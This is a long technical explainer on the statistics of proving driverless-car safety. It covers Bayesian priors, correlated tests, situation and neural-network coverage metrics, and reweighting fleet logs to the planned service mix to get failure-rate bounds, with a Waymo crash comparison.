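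Deaths on the record change the result sharply. Zhao and colleagues consider one death and a claimed rate of 0.412 per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 243 million miles, while theirs requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The prior belief allows any rate between the floor and the goal, so the worst case now puts the whole 90% at the floor, where a death is almost impossible. One death then counts heavily against the claim that the car meets its goal. This assumption is very pessimistic, since few people think that cars meeting their goal would be that close to perfect. An assessor who could defend a more detailed belief would need fewer miles.

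The worst-case prior also depends on the question being asked. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for the wrong question makes the answer too optimistic. It is therefore not enough to state in a safety case that the prior was conservative.

Supporting a claim with failure-free miles becomes practical when the target is modest. The 2019 paper gives the example of vehicles on inspection missions on offshore rigs, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 miles without failure are enough to support the claim, whereas the classical formula requires about 3,000.

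### Where the prior confidence comes from

In the RAND example, starting with 90% confidence instead of even odds reduces the failure-free driving required by about 204 million miles. An assessor should therefore ask that the evidence for the higher starting confidence be as strong as 204 million miles without a failure.

Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources of evidence. Developers can run simulations. They can verify the safety subsystem, which may do something as simple as stopping the car and so, unlike a neural network, may be open to conventional proof. They can also look at how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long operation.

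The historical argument is the most direct, and it works best where there is a long history, as there is for nuclear protection systems. Driverless cars do not yet have a large population of earlier designs that engineers verified in the same way and then observed for decades. The argument from a safety subsystem is also incomplete, because a stopping function may work perfectly and still stay idle if the car has not detected a cyclist. To support 90% confidence in the fatality rate of the whole car, the developers must show that the subsystem acts when it needs to, and that stopping is safe when it does.

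Companies submit intensive and expensive analyses to show that accidents are improbable enough for a system to operate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that these analyses are "so often wrong", and he does not attribute this to wickedness. If they often fail in established industries, 90% confidence needs unusually good support in a new one.

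Whatever its source, the prior must rest on evidence other than the test driving. If the fleet's engineers became 90% confident because the first 600,000 km went well, they cannot use that 90% as the prior and then count the same 600,000 km again in the update. A safety case can guard against this double counting by recording the prior, with its reasons and a date, before the test driving begins.

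### What correlated tests do to the claim

The calculations so far have all treated kilometres or tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out how a small doubt about independence affects an assessor's conclusions. Their model uses the probability that a test fails and the probability that it fails given that the previous one did. The tests are independent if these probabilities are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. At the extreme, all the tests succeed or fail together, so a thousand tests without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

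In the baseline example, the assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim at most one in 10,000. Each test without a failure raises confidence in that claim if the test results are independent. When the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises to a peak, and further tests without a failure then lower it.

As a run of tests without failures grows, it becomes easier to explain by tests that all have the same outcome than by independent tests of a very reliable system. A system that fails independently on one demand in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row, but only a 0.005% chance of passing a million. A worse system, with a failure probability of one in 10,000, has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests if they all have the same outcome.

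Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim that a failure-free record supports. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests, and under independence the 99% bound on its failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor starts with a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound becomes 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. A 99% claim leaves room for only 1% of doubt. A good system had only a 37% chance of passing every test, so the clean run makes that explanation less likely and raises the probability of correlation enough to fill the 1%.

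Confidence levels off instead of declining if the software might be entirely free of faults, because a perfect system is certain to pass every test and a long clean run never counts against it. The ceiling depends on the starting beliefs. With 70% confidence in perfection and a 5% doubt about correlation, it would be about 93%. Salako and Zhao consider perfection a reasonable possibility for a simple reactor protection system but not for a car that relies on machine learning, so a very long clean record on the road can lower confidence in the claim.

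Oddly, a few failures can help. If one test fails and the next succeeds, that rules out the most pessimistic explanation, which is that all tests have the same outcome. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successful tests needed. Consecutive failures increase that number further because they are evidence that failures cluster.

These are worst cases, and regulators should not read them as advice to stop testing when things go well. In practice, they show that beyond some point, checking why the record is clean is more useful than another million kilometres of the same driving. Salako and Zhao name some innocent-looking causes of a clean record: the tests may have been easy by chance, the test generator may never produce the inputs on which the software fails, or the people and programs that judge the results may miss failures.

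An operator can investigate each of these doubts. It could compare its collision log with repair bills, feed known failures into the reporting system to see whether it reports them, and spread its wet-night driving over many storms. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, separate statistical uncertainty from the possibility that an assumption is false. They call a reason to doubt an assumption a *defeater*, and the developers have to answer it in the safety case. For the fleet, "the roads were too easy" would be an obvious defeater. To answer it, the operator needs a list of the hard situations and a count of how many are in the log.

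## Measuring which situations the evidence covers

To count the hard situations in a log, an operator first has to divide the system's domain into pieces that a program can recognise. Combining attribute values, as Shakeri does, gives only four pieces for the hypothetical fleet's table. A realistic description of driving needs many more attributes, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

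### Attributes, values and combinations

Suppose the operator describes each moment of driving by ten attributes, such as light, road surface, road type and traffic density, and each attribute has four possible values. The evidence must then contain the following number of items, depending on how strict the assessor is.

| What has to appear in the evidence | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of every attribute | 10 × 4 | 40 |
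| Every pair of values from two attributes | 45 × 4² | 720 |
| Every triple of values from three attributes | 120 × 4³ | 7,680 |
| Every full combination | 4¹⁰ | 1,048,576 |

Ten attributes form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Requiring the record to cover every combination of values across all ten is unrealistic. Even if each of the fleet's million kilometres covered a different combination, more than 48,000 would still be missing.

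*Combinatorial coverage*, also called t-way coverage, is a more modest measure. The assessor picks a small number t and measures the share of possible combinations of any t attributes that appears in the evidence. With t = 2, each test covers 45 pairs, so covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests, and a good selection program can do it in well under a hundred. Covering every triple takes at least 64. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) lists t-way selection among the ways to get close to full coverage from a limited number of samples.

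The method assumes that most faults need only two or three conditions to coincide. If the fleet's software fails whenever a cyclist is ahead on a wet road in the dark, tests that cover every triple of conditions will include that combination, but tests that cover every pair may not. A hundred tests contain less than 0.01% of the full combinations, so they will probably miss a fault that depends on five particular values.

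Some combinations cannot occur, such as a dry road surface in heavy rain. The operator has to remove these from the total, or coverage can never reach 100%. The operator could raise its coverage by declaring combinations impossible when the evidence merely doesn't include them, so an assessor should check what it removed and why.

The fleet's records include only two attributes, so its pairs are the four cells of its table. Its coverage would still be 100% if it had driven one kilometre on wet nights instead of 10,000.

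### Situation coverage

Developers of ordinary software often measure which lines of code their tests have run. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae argue in *Situation coverage* (2015) that robot developers also need to measure which external situations their tests have covered. For example, a driving program might have separate code for dry, wet and icy weather. Tests that run all three parts would not reveal that the program has no sensible plan for snow.

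Their worked example is a simulated car. Roads can meet a junction from any combination of north, south, east and west, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes. The car also has to deal with four types of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians. Requiring each shape and each type of road user to appear somewhere in the tests gives 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover, while requiring each type to appear at each shape gives 15 × 4 = 60.

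A tester could count a lorry at a crossroads as covered as soon as the simulated map contains both, but the car might never meet a lorry there. Alexander and colleagues therefore consider it more powerful to score what happens during the run, so that the situation counts as covered only when the car has had to respond to a lorry at a crossroads.

Treating a box as finished after one test assumes that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, everywhere inside it. Software testers call this the *uniformity hypothesis*, and it is easy to violate. For example, a driving program that ignores vehicle length may turn across a junction before a long lorry has cleared it, but only if the two arrive from particular directions with particular timing. The sixty boxes are not divided by direction or timing, so a tester could tick them all without exposing the fault. One remedy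 in the report is to require perhaps ten varied runs in each box.

Alexander and colleagues think a coverage measure has little value without a theory of why its boxes are the right ones. The theory could draw on problems that similar systems have had, on an abstract model of how a robot perceives and acts, or on a systematic breakdown of the environment from general categories into specific ones. The fleet's four boxes have no such theory and are simply the conditions that someone chose to log.

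### Recognising situations in recorded drives

Once the categories are defined, someone has to sort the recordings into them. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) do this by writing each feature of a scenario as a logical formula. A car counts as driving through a junction if its road belongs to a junction for at least 80% of the timestamps in a segment. A pedestrian counts as crossing if, at any moment, they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead.

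The combination of features in a segment determines its scenario class. Three independent yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 classes, so a log that contains only one class has 12.5% coverage. The researchers arrange the features in a tree, which excludes some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

They tested the method on 100 simulated five-minute runs. They analysed each run from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of data.

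| Features included | Share of possible classes seen |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs, plus other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Coverage by the same recordings ranges from 26% to 100%, depending on the list. The recordings are also unevenly spread across classes. When the list combined roads and other road users, 15 of the 175 classes observed accounted for three quarters of the segments. On the full list, 3,702 classes never appeared, which is too many to inspect, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five, including a stop sign in heavy traffic, and these pairs describe gaps simply enough for a test team to act on.

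The data are less varied than 1,104 hours of separate traffic would be. The simulated traffic ran for just over eight hours, and the rest comes from watching the same traffic from different cars.

Real recordings need interpretation, unlike simulators, which supply the exact position of everything. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path, in 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, so labelling them all by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. The researchers instead trained a model that takes in images and text to produce the labels, then used its output to train a much smaller model that runs on data the car has already computed.

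Averaged over the groups of conflict types, 82% of the conflicts the small model reported were correct, and it found 79% of the conflicts present. These figures measure agreement with reference labels that came mostly from another automated tool, although Yildiz and colleagues treat the labels as human. Agreement with careful human labellers could be higher or lower.

Labelling errors matter most for rare situations. If a program wrongly reports a particular type of near miss in one scene out of 10,000, it will report about nine in 90,000 scenes even if the fleet has never had one, and the operator will count that situation as covered. Someone should therefore watch the clips for every situation with only a few reported examples.

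### Scenarios against the ODD, and against the driving data

A database of scenarios can be incomplete because nobody recorded driving in fog, or because the software has no category for the reversing lorries in the recordings. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose a type of metric for each problem. Type I metrics compare the collected scenarios with the ODD and would reveal that fog is missing. Type II metrics compare the scenarios with the driving data and would reveal the unclassified lorries.

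For Type I, they sort scenarios into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and attach tags for relevant details, such as "truck". They count the scenarios N for each pairing of a tag with a category and cap each count at a required number n:

coverage = sum of min(n, N) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The cap prevents a surplus in a common pairing from making up for a shortage in a rare one. The same calculation works for the fleet if kilometres replace scenarios and each of the four cells is given a minimum distance.

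| Distance required in each cell | Credited distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 40,000 of 40,000 km | 100% |
| 50,000 km | 130,000 of 200,000 km | 65% |
| 100,000 km | 200,000 of 400,000 km | 50% |

In the middle row, dry days and dry nights each count for the full 50,000 km, wet days for 20,000 km and wet nights for 10,000 km. The fleet's record can produce any of these scores, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the operator states the minimum and the reason for it.

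de Gelder and colleagues tried their metrics on HighD, a set of drone videos covering more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They used ten categories and 18 tags, which makes 180 pairings. The coverage was 100% with n = 10, but lower with n = 100 because the rarest pairing had only 12 examples. The most common had 102,308. None of the 18 tags described weather or light, so full coverage here would not help anyone decide whether the data include wet nights.

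One Type II metric is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario. For HighD this was about 75%. In the rest, either no vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories describe or no other vehicle was nearby. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings. Replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would do the same, as the researchers point out. The metric is therefore useful for finding gaps but is a poor target, because an operator can raise the figure by broadening its categories.

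Other Type II metrics measure whether the scenarios include each nearby vehicle. In HighD, the scenarios included every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but cars two lanes away never had a main role. More detailed categories would capture more of this behaviour, but each would have fewer examples, which tends to lower the Type I score.

### Attributes without natural boundaries

Speed, distance and rainfall vary continuously, so any boundary between two cells is partly arbitrary. If "light rain" ends at 2 mm an hour, a rate of 2.1 mm is in a different cell from 1.9 mm but may be in the same cell as 9 mm.

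Alternatively, each tested scenario can stand for a small region around it. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues call the size of this region a *coverage volume*. Testing is complete when the regions fill the ODD and each has at least one safe result. Some regions cannot produce a safe result, for instance because a pedestrian steps out too close for any car to stop, and testers have to confirm those cases separately. The researchers admit it is optimistic to assume that the community will agree on how large a region one test can represent. The choice again depends on the uniformity hypothesis, because a region 5 km/h wide is reasonable only if the car behaves much the same throughout it.

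Another approach estimates how densely the data fill the space. A *kernel density estimate* places a small smooth bump over each observation and adds the bumps, so the total is high in common conditions and low in rare ones. De Gelder and colleagues describe an earlier metric that uses the expected error of such an estimate to judge whether there is enough data, but they object that this metric can never reach 100%.

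The amount of data this method needs also grows quickly with the number of attributes. With one attribute and a well-chosen bump width, the expected squared error is proportional to n^(−4/5), where n is the number of observations. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about 18 times as much data. With five attributes the exponent is −4/9, and the same reduction takes about 178 times as much. The error is a total over the whole space, and rare conditions contribute little to it, so an operator could reach a low total error and still know very little about a rare condition such as wet nights.

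Recent work uses similar bumps to define the operating conditions themselves. Engineers usually write the ODD early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive it afterwards from recorded conditions. Each retained record has a bump with a height of 1 at its centre. Where several bumps overlap, the method combines their heights a₁, a₂ and so on into one score:

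score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

A condition one bump width away from a single record scores 0.61, and one that is one width away from two records scores 0.85. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using records they held back. If they have examples of conditions that are definitely outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until those examples score low enough.

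Repeated visits do not enlarge this domain, because the method merges nearly identical records and stores the number of visits separately as evidence of coverage. This separation is sensible, since where a system has been and how often are different facts. But an ODD derived from a log will fit that log almost by construction, so the operator would learn little by measuring how well the same log covers it. The method would also leave snow out of the fleet's ODD because no car has recorded any, although snow is part of the fleet's target operating domain.

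### Coverage inside a neural network

Some researchers measure coverage inside the software. A neural network is made of many small units, called neurons, that each output a number. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues count a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. *Neuron coverage* is the fraction of neurons covered. Counting the lines of code that tests run is almost useless for these networks. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code but covered at most about a third of the neurons.

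In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test sets designed to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular predictions. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. The measure also has little meaning in a safety case, because a neuron need not correspond to anything an assessor would recognise, such as a cyclist or a wet road.

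*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2019) introduced *surprise adequacy*, a measure of how unfamiliar an input is to a particular network. In one version, the tester records the network's neuron outputs for the new input and proceeds as follows.

1. Find the closest pattern among the training inputs of the class that the network predicted, and call the distance to it a.
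2. From that training pattern, find the closest pattern belonging to any other class, and call the distance to it b.
3. Divide a by b. A result near zero means that the input resembles familiar examples of its class, and a larger result means that it is more surprising.

To turn surprise values into a coverage score, the tester divides a range of values into intervals and reports the share of intervals that the test set reaches. The tester chooses the upper end of the range and the number of intervals. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, also found that the values can be highly sensitive to randomness in training. Two copies of a network trained on the same data could therefore give different scores for the same tests.

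The fleet's engineers could still use surprise values to pick out unusual images for a person to examine, including kinds of scene that have no column in the log. They would have to recalculate the values after each retraining.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Researchers can test a coverage measure by planting known faults in a system and checking whether tests chosen for coverage find more of them than random tests do. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) built a simple simulated car that had to reach a target on a map without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Each distance had six levels, which gave 6³ = 216 combinations, or cells.

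The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that fell into an empty cell. The random method simulated every map it generated until it had used the same computing time. The researchers ran each map with seven planted faults, one at a time, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 216 | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
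| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average number of faults revealed by a map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |

The guided method covered more than twice as many cells but found no additional faults. Its maps were slightly better individually, but their routes were also longer on average, which gave the car more chances to overtake, and two of the faults appeared only during overtaking. The small advantage may therefore come from longer drives rather than greater variety. In a further experiment, where coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault.

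The measurements were also noisy. About a third of runs ended in an accident even without a planted fault. If the faulty code ran and an unrelated accident followed, the experiment still counted the fault as found. Of the 20 faults they had written, Hawkins and Alexander chose seven that were easy to trigger so that the effects would stand out from this background. That choice also made the faults easy for random testing to find.

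Tahir and Alexander later compared the two methods at a simulated T-junction, and random tests produced more failures. Their faults were severe, so Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the comparison with milder ones and expected coverage to do better. The simulated car used a camera and a neural network to detect another vehicle and brake. The guided method favoured weather conditions and junction situations that it had used least so far. The researchers planted three faults:

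- The car needed 80% confidence before accepting that it had seen a vehicle, up from 70%.
- It ignored vehicles too far from the centre of the image, with stricter limits than normal.
- It waited until a vehicle was within 1.5 metres before braking, instead of 2.5.

Random testing again did better overall. The two methods were about equal on the second fault. With the third, late braking, the guided tests recorded 27 failures, fewer than with no planted fault. Late braking should not make a car safer, so chance or some quirk of the simple simulated car must have had a large effect. Proma and Alexander suggest that the basic algorithm and single camera were responsible. The comparison also counts failures rather than faults, so a method that happens to repeat one dangerous condition can record many failures from a single fault.

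These are small experiments on simple simulated cars, so they do not show that situation coverage never helps. But the lack of an advantage is more convincing because Alexander, who helped to propose the method, took part in all three experiments and hoped for the opposite result.

The defenders reply that the software was too immature, because nearly any set of tests will find faults in a program that has them almost everywhere. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help with mature systems, whose remaining faults appear only when several conditions combine or events occur in a specific sequence. Proma and Alexander suggest adding more types of road, moving obstacles, pedestrians and cyclists to the situations.

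This reply is plausible, because if a fault appears only in a situation that a random generator produces once in 10,000 runs, random testing will need 10,000 runs on average to reach it, whereas a guided method that can construct the situation could reach it almost immediately. None of the faults in the 2019 experiment was hidden in this way, since random testing found all seven while filling just over a third of the cells.

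Alexander and colleagues argue that situations this rare can still matter in service, because a generator's frequencies will always be slightly wrong and some situations that are very rare in the generator will be more common on the road. They suggest that, when the target is one in a million, the tester might need to estimate a situation's probability at one in a hundred million to ignore it safely.

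*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025), a later study from the same university, does not settle the matter because it did not compare its method with random testing. It tested a simulated drone in a mine, using five attributes with two values each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. The drone hit a bar in total darkness, and all three planted faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, led to safety violations that the system detected. But with two equally likely lighting conditions, random testing would also fly the drone in darkness half the time.

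There is already good support for a more modest use of situation coverage, as a check on tests chosen by other means. Alexander and colleagues think this may be its most valuable use. If the box for driving beside a tram is empty, the fleet's operator learns that nobody has tested the cars in that situation, whether or not coverage finds more faults than random testing.

### Why coverage does not give a failure rate

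Suppose the simulated car passes one test in each of the sixty junction boxes, so its coverage is 100%. If the uniformity hypothesis were exactly true, meaning that the car always behaved the same way within a box, those sixty tests would show that it passes in every situation on the list. But if its behaviour varies within a box, one success is very weak evidence, because a car that fails 90% of the time in that box would still pass a single test 10% of the time.

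Under the zero-failure method, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability in a box is 95% after one clean test. Ten independent clean tests, drawn from the situations that the car would meet in that box, reduce the bound to 26%. Pooling all sixty single tests would give a bound of about 5%, but only if the tester had drawn them according to the operational profile. Coverage-guided testing is instead designed to test rare boxes as much as common ones.

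Alexander and colleagues accept this limit. They say testing alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one dangerous software failure per 10,000 hours, although it can contribute to stronger claims alongside other evidence. They compare situation coverage with the code coverage that aviation software rules require. In their view, there is very little justification for relying on code coverage alone, but using it as part of a broader safety effort is reasonable.

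The distances behind the fleet's four ticks support very different claims. Under the same assumptions as before, driving 900,000 km on dry days without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of 3.3 failures per million km in that condition. The 10,000 km on wet nights gives a bound of 300 per million km. To make a claim about the planned service from the four records, the operator also has to account for how often each condition will occur.

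## Matching past exposure to the planned service

Wet nights make up 1% of the hypothetical fleet's log and 10% of its planned service. If the operator knows both figures, it can correct for the mismatch by giving each wet-night kilometre more weight. The right calculation depends on whether the operator is estimating how often something happens or estimating an upper limit on the rate of a failure that has not happened yet.

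### Complete evidence and representative evidence

The fleet's log is complete, meaning that its coverage is 100%, but unrepresentative.

A small random sample tends to get the proportions of common conditions right but miss rare situations. If the operator drew 100 trips at random from the planned service, the shares of wet and dry driving would be roughly right. But a situation that arises on one trip in 1,000, such as an ambulance approaching on the wrong side of the road, would be absent from about 90% of such samples. The operator could stage the missing encounter on a test track. That would distort the proportions, but this matters little if the operator records which trips it staged and weights them accordingly.

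### Testing data against a target distribution

Before engineers can judge whether data are representative, they have to state what the proportions should be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* for neural networks that steer one aircraft away from another. European aviation guidance asks for both complete and representative data for this use. For each input, such as the difference in altitude, the team looks for a target distribution in real operating data. If no such data exist, they turn to reference simulations, then to physical reasoning, and finally to expert judgement.

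The study tried the method on 1.97 million rows of data from older simulations. It divided the range of most inputs into 100 bins and compared the share of the data in each bin with the target share. The standard tool for this is the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared gaps between the actual and target shares and checks whether chance could explain the total. It works badly on large datasets because even tiny gaps make the data fail. If the target is an even split between two bins and the data split 50.1% to 49.9%, 10,000 rows pass easily, but 1.97 million rows fail. In the study, even an input that matched its target almost perfectly failed.

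Stefani and colleagues therefore measured the size of the mismatch in two ways. In both, P is a bin's target share and Q is its share of the data.

- The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the sum of P × ln(P ÷ Q). It grows quickly when the data contain very little of something that the target includes. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers replace a zero share with one in a million.
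- *Cramér's V* is the square root of the chi-squared total divided by the number of rows, so it does not grow just because the dataset is large.

They count a KL divergence of 0.5 or a V of 0.4 as a failure. These thresholds are their own guidance and have no regulatory force.

| Input | Bins containing data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
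| Difference in altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Bearing to the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The bearing data fill 99% of the bins but still fail on KL divergence, so data can cover nearly every bin in badly wrong proportions. The altitude result is harder to interpret because the researchers assumed the target distribution. Most of the simulated aircraft were within 500 feet of each other's altitude, while the target extended to 2,800 feet. But the researchers acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small differences, so the target may be wrong as well as the data. As with categories and priors, an operator should record the target and its source before making the comparison.

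By the same measures, the fleet's log does not match its planned service, with a KL divergence of 0.56 and a V of 0.80. If its 10,000 km of wet nights had been dry days instead, the KL divergence would rise to 1.47, but V would rise only to 0.82 because it hardly distinguishes a scarce condition from a missing one. To guard against missing conditions, Stefani and colleagues require data in every bin before they compare proportions.

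### Conditions that occur together

Stefani and colleagues check one input at a time, so they can miss errors in how the inputs combine. A log could exactly match the fleet's planned 35% night driving and 25% wet driving, yet have anywhere from zero to 25% of its driving on wet nights.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how to specify the combinations too. The modeller starts with an ontology, a structured description of what can occur and with what properties, which sorts every situation into a class. The modeller then states how often each property occurs on its own and describes the dependencies between properties as functions, for example that it tends to be warmer in summer than in winter. An algorithm calculates the probability of each class from these inputs. This is much less work than writing a table of probabilities for every combination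 of circumstances. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a model for driverless trains that includes weather, track curves, signals and road crossings.

Testers can draw random test cases from such a model, or use it to reinterpret tests they already have. Wiesbrock's example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is (3 × 85 + 4 × 95) ÷ 7, or 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the cat and dog results in that ratio.

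Wiesbrock allows old tests to be reused in this way only if every class that matters contains some data and the tester recalculates the statistical significance, which weighting changes. The model's probabilities also need a source. The modeller can consult national statistics for cats and dogs, but nobody publishes how often a person stands on a curved track in fog.

### Weighting the kilometres

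The operator weights each condition in the fleet's log by q/p, where q is the condition's share of the planned service and p is its share of the log.

| Conditions | Share of log (p) | Planned share (q) | Weight (q ÷ p) | Events | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 90 | 50 |
| Dry night | 7% | 25% | 3.57 | 14 | 50 |
| Wet day | 2% | 15% | 7.5 | 8 | 60 |
| Wet night | 1% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
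| Total | 100% | 100% | | 122 | 260 |

The operator should therefore expect about 260 hard-braking events per million kilometres of service, more than twice the rate in the log. But this estimate is uncertain, because 100 of the 260 are estimated from only ten logged events on wet nights.

Statisticians describe this loss of precision with an *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = n ÷ sum of (q² ÷ p)

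For the fleet the sum is 3.30, so the effective sample size is about 303,000 km. A weighted estimate from the million logged kilometres is about as precise as an unweighted one from 303,000 km driven in the planned proportions. This equivalence is exact only if the event is equally common in all four conditions. In the example, hard braking is ten times as common on wet nights as on dry days, so the weighted estimate is only as precise as an unweighted one from about 157,000 km.

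### A failure bound for the planned mix

Because the fleet has had no failures, its weighted failure rate is zero whatever weights are used. Putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives 3 ÷ 303,000, or about 10 failures per million km, but this is not a valid 95% bound. If the cars failed only on wet nights, at 99 failures per million km, the rate in the planned service would be 9.9 per million. The fleet would still have a 37% chance of driving its 10,000 km of wet nights without a failure.

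A valid bound has to allow for the worst way the failures could be distributed across the conditions. If the four conditions have failure rates r₁ to r₄ and logged distances n₁ to n₄, the chance of seeing no failures is exp(−(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃ + n₄r₄)). This chance is at least 5% as long as the sum in the brackets, the expected number of failures, is no more than about 3. The assessor then finds the rates within this limit that give the highest failure rate in the planned service. This happens when all three expected failures are in a single condition, which gives a planned rate of 3q ÷ n, where q is that condition's share of the planned service. The bound is the largest such rate, which is 3 divided by the smallest value of n ÷ q.

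| Conditions | Logged distance (n) | n ÷ q | Planned failure rate if all the risk is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 900,000 km | 1,800,000 km | 1.7 per million km |
| Dry night | 70,000 km | 280,000 km | 10.7 per million km |
| Wet day | 20,000 km | 133,000 km | 22.5 per million km |
| Wet night | 10,000 km | 100,000 km | 30 per million km |

The fleet's bound is 30 failures per million km, ten times the pooled figure. Its million kilometres therefore give the same bound as 100,000 km driven in the planned proportions. Calculating a separate 95% bound for each condition and averaging them by planned share would give 65 failures per million km. This is needlessly pessimistic because it assumes that all four failure rates are at their limits at once, in which case the chance of seeing no failures would be about 6 in a million.

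The effective sample size indicates how precisely the operator can estimate the rate of an event in the log, such as hard braking. When the log contains no failures, the bound shows how high the failure rate could still be.

The bound also shows where more driving would help. Another million kilometres on dry days would leave it at 30 per million. Another 10,000 km on wet nights without a failure would lower it to 22.5, and wet days would then be the weakest condition. To lower the bound for the planned service to 3 per million, the fleet would need another 400,000 km: 180,000 on dry nights, 130,000 on wet days and 90,000 on wet nights. If it kept its present mix of conditions, it would need another nine million km.

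If the operator adds a condition that the fleet has never met, the log no longer gives an upper bound on the planned failure rate. Suppose 1% of the planned service will be in snow. The logged distance in snow is zero, so n ÷ q is zero and the formula divides by zero. A car that failed once per kilometre in snow would add 10,000 failures per million km to the planned rate, and the current log would be no different. The operator has to exclude snow from the service, drive in it, or bound the failure rate with other evidence.

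Such evidence can also tighten the bound for conditions that are in the log. If engineers could show that no condition is more than ten times as dangerous as a dry day, the worst case would no longer have all the risk on wet nights, and the bound would fall from 30 to about 8.7 per million km. They would have to show this for the system itself, because its difficulties may differ from those of human drivers.

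### Crash rates in four cities

Comparisons between driverless cars and people raise the same problem, since both groups drive in a mix of conditions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate. They also read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only incidents that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, since companies had to report even trivial scrapes.

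Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

| | Waymo miles | Share of Waymo miles | Share of human miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 56% | 43% | 1.10 | 4.63 |
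| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 32% | 12% | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 10% | 41% | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 1% | 4% | 3.60 | 3.48 |

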